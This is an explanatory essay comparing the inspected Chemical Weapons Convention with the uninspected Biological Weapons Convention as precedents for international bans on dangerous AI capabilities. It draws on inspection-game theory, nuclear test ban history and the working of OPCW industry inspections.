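# Verified bans and norm-only bans as models for prohibiting dangerous AI capabilities

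## Two treaties and the AI capabilities some want banned

Almost every state has renounced biological and chemical weapons by joining the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997. Both treaties forbid members to develop, make, acquire, keep or transfer these weapons, and require them to get rid of any they already have. Only the CWC has a system for checking that members comply. They report on their chemical industries to an international organisation, which sends inspectors. BWC members exchange yearly reports that nobody verifies, and rely on widespread revulsion at the use of disease as a weapon.

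Some scientists, former heads of government and campaigners want international bans on the most dangerous kinds of artificial intelligence. They cite both treaties as precedents to answer the objection that rival powers would never agree. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, make this argument. In September 2025 they launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which cites both treaties, at the United Nations. More than 300 prominent people signed it, including Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that runs the chemical weapons inspections.

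Anyone who wants to copy these precedents has to choose between them. A *verified ban* requires its parties to declare relevant activities and accept inspection by others; the CWC is the main example. A *norm-only ban* has no inspection and relies on stated commitments, voluntary transparency and stigma; the BWC is the main example. Both treaties are legally binding, and the labels describe only how states uphold them.

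### What the treaties forbid, and who checks

The core of the BWC is one sentence, reprinted in the *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), 2026). Members undertake "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins without a peaceful justification, or the equipment to deliver them. The sentence does not forbid use, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already forbidden it in war, and a state that complies with the BWC would have no biological weapons to use.

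The CWC bans all use of chemical weapons. Members must also destroy their stocks, and destroy or convert the factories that made them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, set out these duties in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2025), a background document for a UN conference. By August 2025, members had destroyed all 72,304 tons of chemical weapons they had declared.

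The BWC has no comparable organisation. It has an Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, which described its situation in a 2025 companion document titled with the BWC's full official name. The unit is authorised to have four staff, up from three.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 29 April 1997 | 26 March 1975 |
| Forbids | Developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring and using chemical weapons | Developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring biological and toxin weapons; in effect also using them |
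| Members | 193 states | 189 states |
| States outside | Egypt, Israel, North Korea, South Sudan | Chad, Djibouti, Egypt, Eritrea, Haiti, Israel, Somalia, Syria |
| Reporting | Compulsory declarations of weapons, weapons factories and certain industrial activities | Yearly reports, which about three in five members send in |
| Inspection | Regular visits by OPCW inspectors; short-notice "challenge" inspections at a member's request | None |
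| Remedy for suspicion | Request a challenge inspection (no state has yet done so) | Consult the other state, or complain to the UN Security Council |

The BWC's yearly reports, which members call confidence-building measures, are the nearest thing it has to verification. Members agreed on them in 1986, eleven years after the treaty took effect. Each April, states should report their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, past weapons work and vaccine plants. The BWC Implementation Support Unit reported in September 2025 that the record was 113 reports in a year. UNODA estimates that Israel would owe only 11,922 US dollars if it joined the treaty, and Djibouti only 21.

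Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have been discussing since 2023 whether to add measures on compliance and verification. After their August 2026 session, they had five negotiating days left to finish a report for the treaty's next review conference in 2027, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), an article from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

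The CWC, which has inspectors, has slightly more members than the BWC, which has none. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, counts 193 CWC members. North Korea joined the BWC and stayed out of the CWC, but six other states have accepted chemical inspections without joining the BWC. The commitment is light for many governments. By August 2025 the OPCW had made 4,891 industry inspections in a little over 80 countries, so roughly half the members or more had never received one. A long list of members is therefore weak evidence that the few states with something worth inspecting would let inspectors in. Leading AI development is also concentrated in a few states.

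### Banning by purpose, inspecting by list

Most of what goes into a chemical or biological weapon is *dual-use*, meaning it also has peaceful uses. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. Outlawing it would close their factories, but a treaty that banned only a list of known poisons would miss any invented later.

The CWC's drafters got round this by defining a chemical weapon by its purpose. Article II, as published by the OPCW, covers all toxic chemicals and their ingredients "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only if the type and quantity fit the purpose. This rule is called the *general purpose criterion*. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not exploit toxicity, and law enforcement.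 A water company may hold as much chlorine as it needs for disinfection, but chlorine released in order to kill is a chemical weapon, as the disarmament website The Trench explained in *What is a chemical weapon?*. A chemical does not have to be on any list to count as a weapon, according to the OPCW's own explainer, *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, so the ban already covers agents that no one has yet made.

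The BWC applies a similar test but has no lists. A laboratory may keep a few vials of anthrax bacteria to try out a vaccine, but that purpose would not explain industrial fermenters full of the same bacteria.

Defining chemical weapons by purpose works well as a definition but gives inspectors little guidance, because they cannot visit every building where somebody might misuse a chemical. The CWC therefore also has *schedules*, three lists of chemicals graded by risk and civilian use. The OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019) explains them. Sarin, a nerve agent with next to no civilian use, is on Schedule 1. Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas and also a solvent for inks and dyes, is on Schedule 2. Phosgene, which industry makes in bulk, is on Schedule 3. The lists determine which activities states must declare and inspectors may follow up. They do not define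 what a chemical weapon is, so chlorine can be one even though it is on none of the lists.

The prohibition is therefore much broader than the routine checking. An AI treaty could work the same way, banning a broad class of systems defined by what they do or what they are for, with inspectors sent only where some simpler, measurable sign appears.

The two treaties also overlap. Ricin, a poison from castor beans, is a toxin under the BWC and a Schedule 1 chemical under the CWC, so a state that makes it for war breaks both. Only the CWC provides for inspectors. For toxins at least, the treaties differ on inspection more because of what governments were willing to accept in 1972 and 1993 than because of the substance.

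### What developers build, and how people measure it

The AI systems in dispute are mostly large models like the ones behind chatbots and coding assistants. Such a model consists of a very large file of numbers, called parameters or *weights*, and a comparatively short program that runs them. *Training* sets the weights. Computers feed the model text, images or practice problems, measure the error in its output, adjust each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeat this for weeks or months. Programmers don't write in the resulting abilities one by one, so developers find out much of what a model can do by testing it afterwards.

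*Compute* is the processing power that goes into training or running a model. Engineers count the computation of a training run in *FLOP*, floating-point operations, each of which is one sum or multiplication on numbers with a decimal point. For an ordinary language model there is a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens in the training data

A token is a word or a piece of one. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is just above the *compute threshold*, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies, of 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act as adopted in 2024. Such a threshold is attractive to treaty drafters because two governments can agree on a number of operations and write it down. However, it measures the computation used in training,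 which is only an indirect measure of what the finished model can do.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. An *open-weight model* has parameters that anyone can download, copy and modify, and its developer cannot recall the copies.

### A use, a capability or a line of development

The term "dangerous AI" is too vague for a treaty, which must specify what it bans. The proposals differ a good deal in what they would ban.

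States could ban a use. For example, they might agree never to attack one another's hospitals or power grids with an autonomous cyber agent, an AI system that breaks into computers step by step without a human directing it. Owning the agent would stay lawful, more or less by necessity, because a company can use the same program to find and fix holes in its own network. Investigators would have to establish whether an attack took place, whether an AI agent carried it out, and who sent it. They would work after the damage, from the victim's logs and any traces the intruder left. Inspecting the attacker's data centre before the attack would have revealed nothing unlawful.

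A *capability ban* forbids building or possessing a system that can do a given thing, whatever its owner intends to do with it. To verify a ban on models that can give expert help with biological weapons, inspectors would have to learn that a model exists, get access to it, and test whether it can give such help. They would have to test it again without its safeguards, because a later owner may remove the refusals that the developer trained in. They would also want to know who else has a copy.

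A general purpose criterion for AI models would at least protect vaccine researchers, who need much of the same biology as an attacker. But a model's purpose would be harder to verify than a chemical factory's. An inspector can check whether a factory's tonnage fits its stated purpose, but quantity can't be used to check a model, because a researcher and an attacker each need only one copy.

Other proposals would stop a whole line of development, above all the attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Supporters of such a ban want to stop the system from being built, not test it once it is finished, so inspectors would have to start by checking chips, data centres, large training runs and conceivably the research itself. At that stage nobody can say for certain what the result would be. Inspectors would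 therefore need a proxy for superintelligence, the obvious candidate being a compute threshold, and their checks would be only as good as that proxy.

The further a ban extends from use back towards development, the earlier checks must happen and the deeper they must reach into other people's laboratories. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but left states free to make and store them. The BWC and the CWC banned making them. However, the BWC extended the ban to possession without providing anyone to check it. It would be easy to draft an AI treaty that likewise extends a ban from use to development without providing for checks.

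Small differences in wording matter for the same reason. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* separates red lines on AI uses, such as handing nuclear launch decisions to a machine, from red lines on AI "behaviors" (what systems can do). It offers the items as examples and endorses none in particular. Under behaviours, the example on weapons of mass destruction would prohibit *deploying* AI systems that help develop them. That wording would let a company or an army build such a model and keep it for itself. The example on self-replication would prohibit *developing* as well as deploying systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. Outsiders can often start checking compliance with a deployment ban by testing the product on sale, but checking a development ban requires access to the developer's premises.

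### Four possible answers

One answer is to follow the CWC, which has declarations, inspectors and a standing organisation to employ them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five arrangements for controlling dangerous technology, including the CWC and the BWC, and argues that, given AI's potential strategic value, effective verification will probably have to be the foundation of any international agreement. As a warning, it cites the Soviet Union, which ran a huge secret biological weapons programme while a member of the BWC. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also want auditable verification and an independent body, and suggest the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, as a model. However, five case studies are too few to establish a general rule, and one of the cases with inspections counts against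 this view, since Syria used chemical weapons after joining the CWC.

A second answer is to follow the BWC and settle for a clear prohibition, voluntary reports and stigma. The main argument for this is speed, since governments could state a norm at little expense before engineers have worked out how to inspect a model. UNODA credits the BWC with a strong norm against using biological weapons, though UNODA is not a neutral judge, because its toolkit exists to recruit members. AI already has at least one commitment of this type. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and they attached no means of checking. The weakness of this approach is that a government that suspects its rival of cheating has no agreed way to find out, and may decide to cheat first.

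States could also combine the two models. They could verify limits on large training runs, which need buildings and electricity, and rely on stigma for bans on particular uses. Or they could adopt a norm-only ban now and add inspections once the tools exist. BWC members have been trying to add verification to their treaty, but they have not succeeded in the half century since it entered into force.

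The last possibility is that neither treaty is much of a guide. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in the law of war at the University of Copenhagen, still drew lessons from the CWC, where inspectors and a taboo together strengthened the law, in an essay on AI weapons for the Hoover Institution. But the essay also describes differences that count against copying the treaty. AI is a family of dual-use technologies, much of it developed by civilian industry, and algorithms leave few physical traces to count. Trabucco concluded that AI weapons are too diffuse to ban outright and favoured adapting the law of armed conflict, or finding a middle way through policy. Wasil and colleagues also studied the START agreements, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces, and suggested that a deal between the United States and China could borrow from them. Two governments can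 settle terms faster than 190, but their agreement would not bind anyone else, including people who have already downloaded an open-weight model.

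## When a ban needs verification: bargaining theory and comparative case studies

Whether a ban needs inspectors depends largely on how much a state could gain by breaking it. A train passenger deciding whether to buy a ticket faces a similar calculation. If a ticket costs 3 euros and the fine is 60, passengers who expect a check on one trip in twenty will pay the same on average whether or not they buy tickets. If checks are more frequent, buying is cheaper. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derived this rule for the Munich transport network and applied a similar one to arms control treaties such as the CWC.

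### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a state gains G if it cheats and nobody finds out in time, and loses S if somebody does. Let p be the probability of *timely detection*, meaning discovery early enough for others to respond before the violation pays off. If complying is worth zero, cheating is worth on average

(1 − p) × G − p × S

The state has no reason to cheat when this is zero or less, which is the case when

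p ≥ G / (G + S)

This is the compliance condition. Only the ratio of G to S matters.

| Gain from undetected cheating | Probability of timely detection needed |
|---|---|
| One ninth of the loss (G = S/9) | 10% |
| Equal to the loss (G = S) | 50% |
| Nine times the loss (G = 9S) | 90% |
| Ninety-nine times the loss (G = 99S) | 99% |

The step from 90% to 99% cuts the share of violations that inspectors may miss from one in ten to one in a hundred. A government that expects an AI system to give it a decisive lead over its rivals belongs in the bottom row or below it. If the lead would also come quickly, others have less time to respond, which lowers p when it needs to be high. Under a norm-only ban, such a government's rivals would have to rely on their spies and the occasional defector to learn of violations.

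A cheat will also look for the weakest point. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of possible rules for large-scale AI, estimates that a system of checks is roughly as good as its least reliable part. If inspectors would catch 99% of illegal training runs in declared data centres but only 60% of those in hidden ones, p is about 60%. That deters a state only if G is at most 1.5 times S.

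False alarms raise the required probability, because a state that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. In Avenhaus's version, inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state with probability α, causing it a loss of F, and the condition becomes p ≥ (G + αF) / (G + S). If G equals S, the false alarm rate is 20% and F is half of S, the required probability rises from 50% to 55%.

Stigma fits into the same formula. Suppose a government loses N by cheating even if nobody finds out, because its scientists refuse the work or its leaders are ashamed of it. The required probability of detection falls to (G − N) / (G + S). With G at 9S and N at 2S, it is 70% instead of 90%. Anyone who defends a norm-only ban on a tempting technology is in effect assuming that N is close to G.

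Unlike the bus company, which sets its own fine, a treaty depends on its members to impose the penalty S. Wasil and colleagues describe the discouraging case of Syria, whose rights the OPCW suspended in 2021 for using chemical weapons, while Russian vetoes protected it in the UN Security Council. As S approaches zero, the required p approaches 100%, and if S is zero, even certain detection deters nobody. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, analyzes detection but does not specify the response to a violation.

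One worked example for AI gives a much lower requirement than the bottom of the table. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development between the United States and China, in which the only punishment for cheating is that the race resumes. Gan scores keeping the pause at 2.5, undetected cheating at 3.2 and racing at 1.0. G is therefore 0.7 and S is 1.5, so a 32% chance of timely detection is enough. But Gan chose the scores for illustration, and the result depends on them. If undetected cheating were worth 16, the requirement would be 90%. And at 32%, a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, which is too often if one success could cause a catastrophe.

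Gan's point about time depends less on the scores. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a government that starts cheating later catches up faster. In the example, the trailing country would need 12 months to reach the leader's level if it cheated at the start of the pause, but under 6 months if it waited two years, so checks quick enough for the first year would be too slow by the third. With the costs Gan assumes, the monitoring needed after about 19 months costs more than the pause is worth to either side.

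Faster checks raise p and also lower G, because they leave the cheat less time to build a lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes building checks into AI chips, gives this as a reason to expect verified agreements to be more stable.

### Why states refuse inspections that would reassure others

A state can always show that it isn't arming by giving inspectors enough access, and both sides would then save the cost of an arms race. States seldom do this, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that they hold back because of what else the inspectors would see.

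Their model has two states. One might arm in secret, and the other can attack it, arm in response or offer it a deal. The deal has to meet two requirements at once. Monitoring must reveal enough that secret arming doesn't pay, which is the compliance condition again with the cost and speed of arming added. It must also not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it learns than to keep the deal. If τ is the probability that monitoring detects arming, then

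τ(min) ≤ τ ≤ τ(max)

A ban needs more inspection when the temptation to cheat is greater, but states will accept less inspection when valuable secrets lie close to what the inspectors must examine. If a ban needs more inspection than states will accept, no amount of inspection will produce a deal.

In the model, if inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. A state that cheated would gain no head start, because its rival would know at once and could respond as it would have without a deal. On this view even the 99% in the table is attainable, and the obstacle is that access reveals more than compliance. The result assumes that enough access would make detection certain, which was plausible for missiles but is an open question for AI software.

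Iraq shows how badly the two requirements can conflict. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 and had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and sites of the Special Security Office. That office had hidden the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

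Dual-use technology raises the minimum level of inspection a ban needs, because inspectors must look harder to tell civilian from military work. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. Limits on air forces failed because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Checking the factories would have required inspections, which Britain refused partly to hide how far its military stocks had run down. AI resembles aircraft more than battleships in this respect. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships of similar military value.

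Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that check compliance without exposing other military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept the same inspections at home. For the 1987 treaty that eliminated both countries' land-based intermediate-range missiles, it suggested stationing inspectors at a single production plant. A sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals were exaggerating the danger of inspections. Engineers now hope to build similar privacy-preserving checks for AI data centres.

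### Three inspections or seven

The nuclear test ban talks of 1958 to 1963 began with something close to a norm-only ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing while they negotiated, with no inspections. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, records that this moratorium held for nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. A Soviet delegate said afterwards that his country could not let the United States keep its lead in weapons development.

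A permanent test ban would have required on-site inspections, because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. In 1960 the United States suggested 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. By February 1963 the United States had lowered its figure to seven. Neither government got its number from seismologists, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt a government should tolerate.

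The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often maintained that more than three inspections would amount to spying, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of its official history of the talks. In a July 1962 telegram reproduced in the department's *Editorial Note*, Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, wrote that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, but that "probably more important he wants to conceal his relative weakness." This is the fear that Coe and Vaynman describe.

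Carelessness made the disagreement over inspections worse. The chief American negotiator had discussed numbers with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. He said he had mentioned eight to ten inspections, while the Soviet side understood two to four. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three he had offered. Ten days later the three governments initialled a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they needed no inspectors, but underground testing continued.

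Daley takes this episode as a warning for AI and argues that the difficulties there would make one another worse. He considers an agreement in which the United States and China would each declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation, and let the other side monitor it. More access would give more assurance but would expose more secrets. Limiting access would leave doubts, which opponents at home could use to demand still more access. Better AI tools would help inspectors spot violations, but would also help them infer other secrets from the same data.

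The argument is plausible, but Daley doesn't measure how large these effects would be, and the sensor at the missile plant shows that a good design can improve both assurance and secrecy. His agreement is also much easier to sustain than a ban. Both sides could keep building AI as long as they declared it, so a country that cheated would gain only surprise. Daley concedes that even then, a country that expected a durable and decisive lead would have no incentive to join. If that is right, states should agree on limits before anyone is far ahead.

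### When a ban needs little checking

The table's top row covers weapons that offer their owner almost nothing. G is small for these weapons, so a slight risk of exposure is enough to deter cheating. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its work to defence. He did not ask for inspections or wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. He kept the country's chemical weapons, however, to deter chemical attack.

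American officials doubted that germs were much use in battle, since germs act slowly and may drift back over the troops who release them. The United States also had nuclear weapons. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) quotes British analysts who similarly thought biological warfare had a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". The paper argues that members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) did not think verification was possible, and signed anyway because a violation would not critically threaten them. A ban also suited the nuclear powers, because it denied poorer states a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

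Not everyone agreed that biological weapons were useless, though. American trials in the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could spread infectious agents over very large areas, and the Soviet Union expanded its secret programme after signing the BWC. The compliance condition applies to each state separately, so a treaty has to deter the member that most wants the weapon, even if the others have lost interest.

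Whether an AI ban needs verification depends a good deal on what governments believe. A government that expects superintelligence to escape its builder's control would gain little or nothing by building it in secret, since it would be among the first victims. A norm with few checks might then hold. A government that expects to keep control may see superintelligence as the largest prize in history. Persuading governments of the danger could therefore do as much for a ban as inspections, but every government capable of building superintelligence would have to be persuaded and stay persuaded.

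A government's view of a weapon's usefulness can change after it signs a treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited defences against nuclear missiles when such defences would not have altered the strategic balance. The United States withdrew when the technology began to look workable. AI systems are becoming more useful every few months, so a government that agrees to give up a capability it does not want today may want it badly by the time the treaty takes effect.

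### Five agreements and a missing precedent

Bargaining theory can show what verification has to achieve, but case studies are needed to test whether real treaties work this way. Two are now often cited in the debate about AI.

Besides the CWC, the BWC and START, Wasil and colleagues examined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of states that coordinates controls on arms exports. For each, they looked at its purpose, powers and governance, and at what happened when a member broke the rules or came under suspicion. They concluded that inspection powers had been vital to the IAEA and the OPCW, and that the lack of them had undermined the BWC. They also found that consensus rules can paralyse an agreement, as when Russia blocked updates to Wassenaar's control lists, and that help with peaceful nuclear energy or chemistry gives states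 a reason to join.

Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that inspection can help states confirm and respond to violations. They report non-compliance in all five cases, including the three with inspectors, and inspectors did not make the most important discoveries. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, much as defectors exposed the Soviet biological programme. But IAEA inspectors could then go to Iran and confirm the violation, and UN sanctions and a negotiated limit on the programme followed. Nobody had an equivalent right to inspect under the BWC, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections. Even where a right to inspect exists, it depends on the inspected state continuing to honour it, and Russia stopped American inspections of its nuclear forces in 2022.

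Emery-Xu and colleagues asked whether major powers have ever accepted the kind of limit that an AI ban would impose. They compiled a list of arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers gave up developing a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They discount the BWC because nuclear weapons were a better substitute, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, because the superpowers had largely lost interest in such weapons and could easily have detected a violation. Major powers have much more often agreed to keep a weapon from everyone else, as in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a similar arrangement may have to be the basis for governing AI, though they consider it too early to choose.

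This finding is bad news for a ban on the most powerful AI, but it is less solid than it sounds. A state with nuclear weapons can call them a substitute for almost anything, so hardly any treaty could count as a counterexample. The paper's chart of precedents lists the CWC as an example of international verification, and under that treaty the United States and Russia destroyed the two largest declared stockpiles of chemical weapons. The battleship treaties are also hard to reconcile with the claim, because battleships were the main measure of naval power in the 1920s and the leading navies still limited them for over a decade.

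Those treaties, however, capped battleships without abolishing them. Coe and Vaynman point out that limiting a state to a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few hidden weapons matter much less when the state already has a hundred. A ban on an AI capability sets the limit at zero, so a single hidden system would be a serious violation.

Another weakness is that Wasil and colleagues looked only at agreements that exist, so they could not learn why other negotiations failed. Coe and Vaynman include failed negotiations, which is a better test. But they judge how dangerous inspections seemed largely from what officials said at the time, and officials who dislike a treaty have an incentive to exaggerate the danger.

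The main difficulty in comparing the BWC with START is separating the effect of inspections from the effect of the weapon, and a larger sample would not remove it. Governments accepted a biological weapons ban without inspections partly because they expected the weapons to be of little use, and insisted on inspections for missiles because missiles mattered. If anything, the comparison makes norm-only bans look more effective than they are, because they covered weapons that were easier to give up. Even so, the BWC did not stop the Soviet biological weapons programme.

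Nuclear testing comes closer to a fair comparison, because the same governments tried two kinds of ban on the same technology within five years. The moratorium without agreed verification lasted less than three years. The ban on atmospheric tests, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory, has held among its three original parties since 1963. The comparison is still imperfect, because the 1963 treaty allowed underground tests, which gave the parties a substitute for the tests they gave up.

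## How chemical inspections work and what they have found

Inspectors have visited chemical plants under the CWC since 1997, leaving a long record for judging how likely inspections are to catch cheating. That likelihood is very different for sites that states declare and sites they hide.

### One plant, from declaration to report

Suppose a British company makes ink with 12 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, the mustard gas ingredient on Schedule 2.

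The treaty binds only governments, so each member has to pass laws that make companies cooperate. In Britain, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 gives the necessary powers to the energy department, DESNZ. By November 2025, 131 members had comprehensive laws of this kind, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025). The other 62 had partial laws or none, so companies in those countries may have no legal duty to report anything.

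Each year the ink maker tells the department how much thiodiglycol it used. The department adds the figure to Britain's national declaration, which must reach the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year. The UK government sent its declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025. The OPCW (2026) listed 66 states that had something to declare and met the next year's deadline. Diplomat Magazine had earlier counted more than 80 states with chemical plants that fall under the inspection system, so a fair number were probably late.

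The treaty's Verification Annex sets the quantities above which a company must declare its work and inspectors may visit.

| Category | Example | Declare above (per year) | Open to inspection above (per year) | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 grams, if made for research or medicine | Every declared facility | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne (far less for three more dangerous chemicals) | 10 tonnes (again less for those three) | 49 |
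| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Methanol | 200 tonnes (30 if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine) | 200 tonnes | 130 |

The last row covers plants that make none of the listed chemicals but are included because of their equipment. A pesticide factory, for instance, may have reactors and pipework that could also produce a nerve agent.

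At 12 tonnes, the ink maker is above both limits for Schedule 2. OPCW staff choose which of these sites to inspect partly by the risk that the chemical and the plant present, and they would give the ink maker 48 hours' notice. They choose sites with Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals partly at random and give them 120 hours' notice.

Government officials escort the inspectors throughout. In India, the national authority, NACWC, sends escort officers to the plant ahead of the team to help the company prepare a briefing on what it does there. The inspectors have up to four days at a Schedule 2 site and up to one day at a Schedule 3 site or other chemical production facility. They walk through the buildings, compare stocks and production logs with the declaration, and look for equipment the plant doesn't need for its stated business.

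The company can protect its secrets through *managed access*, or inspection under agreed limits. It may cover a control panel or put away papers unrelated to the treaty, provided it finds another way to answer the inspectors' question. The treaty's rules on managed access are most detailed for short-notice challenge inspections, where the inspectors may want to enter a military base.

Sampling works on the same principle. Inspectors can bring a portable gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer, which separates a sample into its ingredients and identifies them. They can set its software to compare the results only with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty. The screen then shows whether a listed chemical is present without revealing the company's recipe, much like the sensor at the Soviet missile plant. But sampling is rare. The OPCW planned and completed only six such missions in 2025.

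Before they leave, the inspectors go over their preliminary findings with the company and its government. They then write a factual report, which the government can comment on and the OPCW keeps confidential. Outsiders can therefore find out how many inspections took place but very little about what the inspectors found.

### Two hundred visits a year

OPCW inspectors made 200 industry visits in 39 states in 2025, according to the organization's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The OPCW plans 210 visits for 2026 and 241, its annual number before the pandemic, for 2027. The director-general warned in March 2026 that rising travel costs and worsening security might prevent even the 210.

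Governments that host many inspections may still support them. India hosted 25 inspections in 2019 and 7 in 2020, by NACWC's count. In its 2025 statement to the treaty's annual conference, *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, India pressed for a return to 241 inspections in total.

The OPCW (2025) adopted a budget of 82.9 million euros for 2026, including 33.2 million for verification. It has about 500 staff, compared with the four authorised for the BWC's support unit. But members paid their contributions so late in 2025 that by October the OPCW had spent its entire reserve fund, which covers about five weeks of operations when full.

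States have declared about 5,000 industrial sites that inspectors may visit, so 200 visits a year reach about 4% of them. If every site were equally likely to be visited, a state that misused one plant for ten years would have about a one-in-three chance of an inspection there (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34). Even if an inspection always exposed the misuse, the compliance condition implies that this risk would deter the state only if its gain from cheating were at most about half its loss from getting caught.

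Inspectors concentrate on the more dangerous chemicals. Only a few hundred sites handle Schedule 2 chemicals in declarable amounts, and they received 49 of the 200 visits, so inspectors would visit the ink maker much more often than a methanol plant. They reach only a small share of the large group of plants in the bottom row.

### Why chemical companies agreed

The main chemical trade associations supported the treaty, even though companies had reason to fight inspections, since a visitor who understands a production process may be able to copy it. Governments had involved the associations early. From the late 1980s, governments held trial inspections at working plants, so companies could find out what an inspector needed to see and ask for changes before the treaty's rules were final. Industry representatives also met government officials at a conference in Canberra in 1989 and publicly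 backed a ban.

The treaty has a separate annex on confidentiality, and the OPCW has a commission to settle disputes over leaks. In the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), the deputy director-general called strict secrecy rules essential because the inspections are intrusive. Biotechnology had no comparable arrangement, and Wasil and colleagues attribute the American rejection of BWC inspections to concerns about proprietary information.

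Trade gave companies a more direct incentive to support the treaty. The CWC forbids members to sell Schedule 1 chemicals to states outside the treaty, and from 2000 it extended the ban to Schedule 2 chemicals. American companies risked losing customers if the United States stayed out. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, their main trade body, estimated that as much as 600 million dollars a year in exports was at risk and lobbied the Senate to ratify. The Senate did so in April 1997, five days before the treaty took effect.

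Chemical companies accepted paperwork and occasional inspections, and in return they kept their foreign markets and got one set of rules for most of the world. They also distanced themselves somewhat from the firms that had helped supply Iraq's chemical weapons programme in the 1980s.

An AI treaty could copy parts of this bargain. Negotiators could run trial inspections at data centres before they draft the rules, and members could refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that stay out. It would be harder to make the treaty as acceptable to industry. The chemical companies gave up little, because they did not want to sell nerve gas and could keep selling their ordinary products. A ban on building more capable AI would take away the product on which the leading AI companies have staked their future, and a confidentiality annex would not make up for that loss.

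### Weapons the inspectors saw destroyed

The destruction of declared stockpiles is the CWC's clearest success. Eight states declared chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors watched the destruction and had confirmed by July 2023 that the last declared stock, in the United States, had been destroyed. Russia and the United States both missed the treaty's extended final deadline of 2012, but they kept paying for the work and letting inspectors watch.

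Inspections continue after the weapons are destroyed. Inspectors recently returned to former weapons factories in Russia and Iraq that had switched to civilian production, under rules for plants converted more than ten years ago. Japan is still digging up and destroying shells that its army abandoned in China in the Second World War. By the end of January 2026, the OPCW had verified the destruction of 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items, about 86%.

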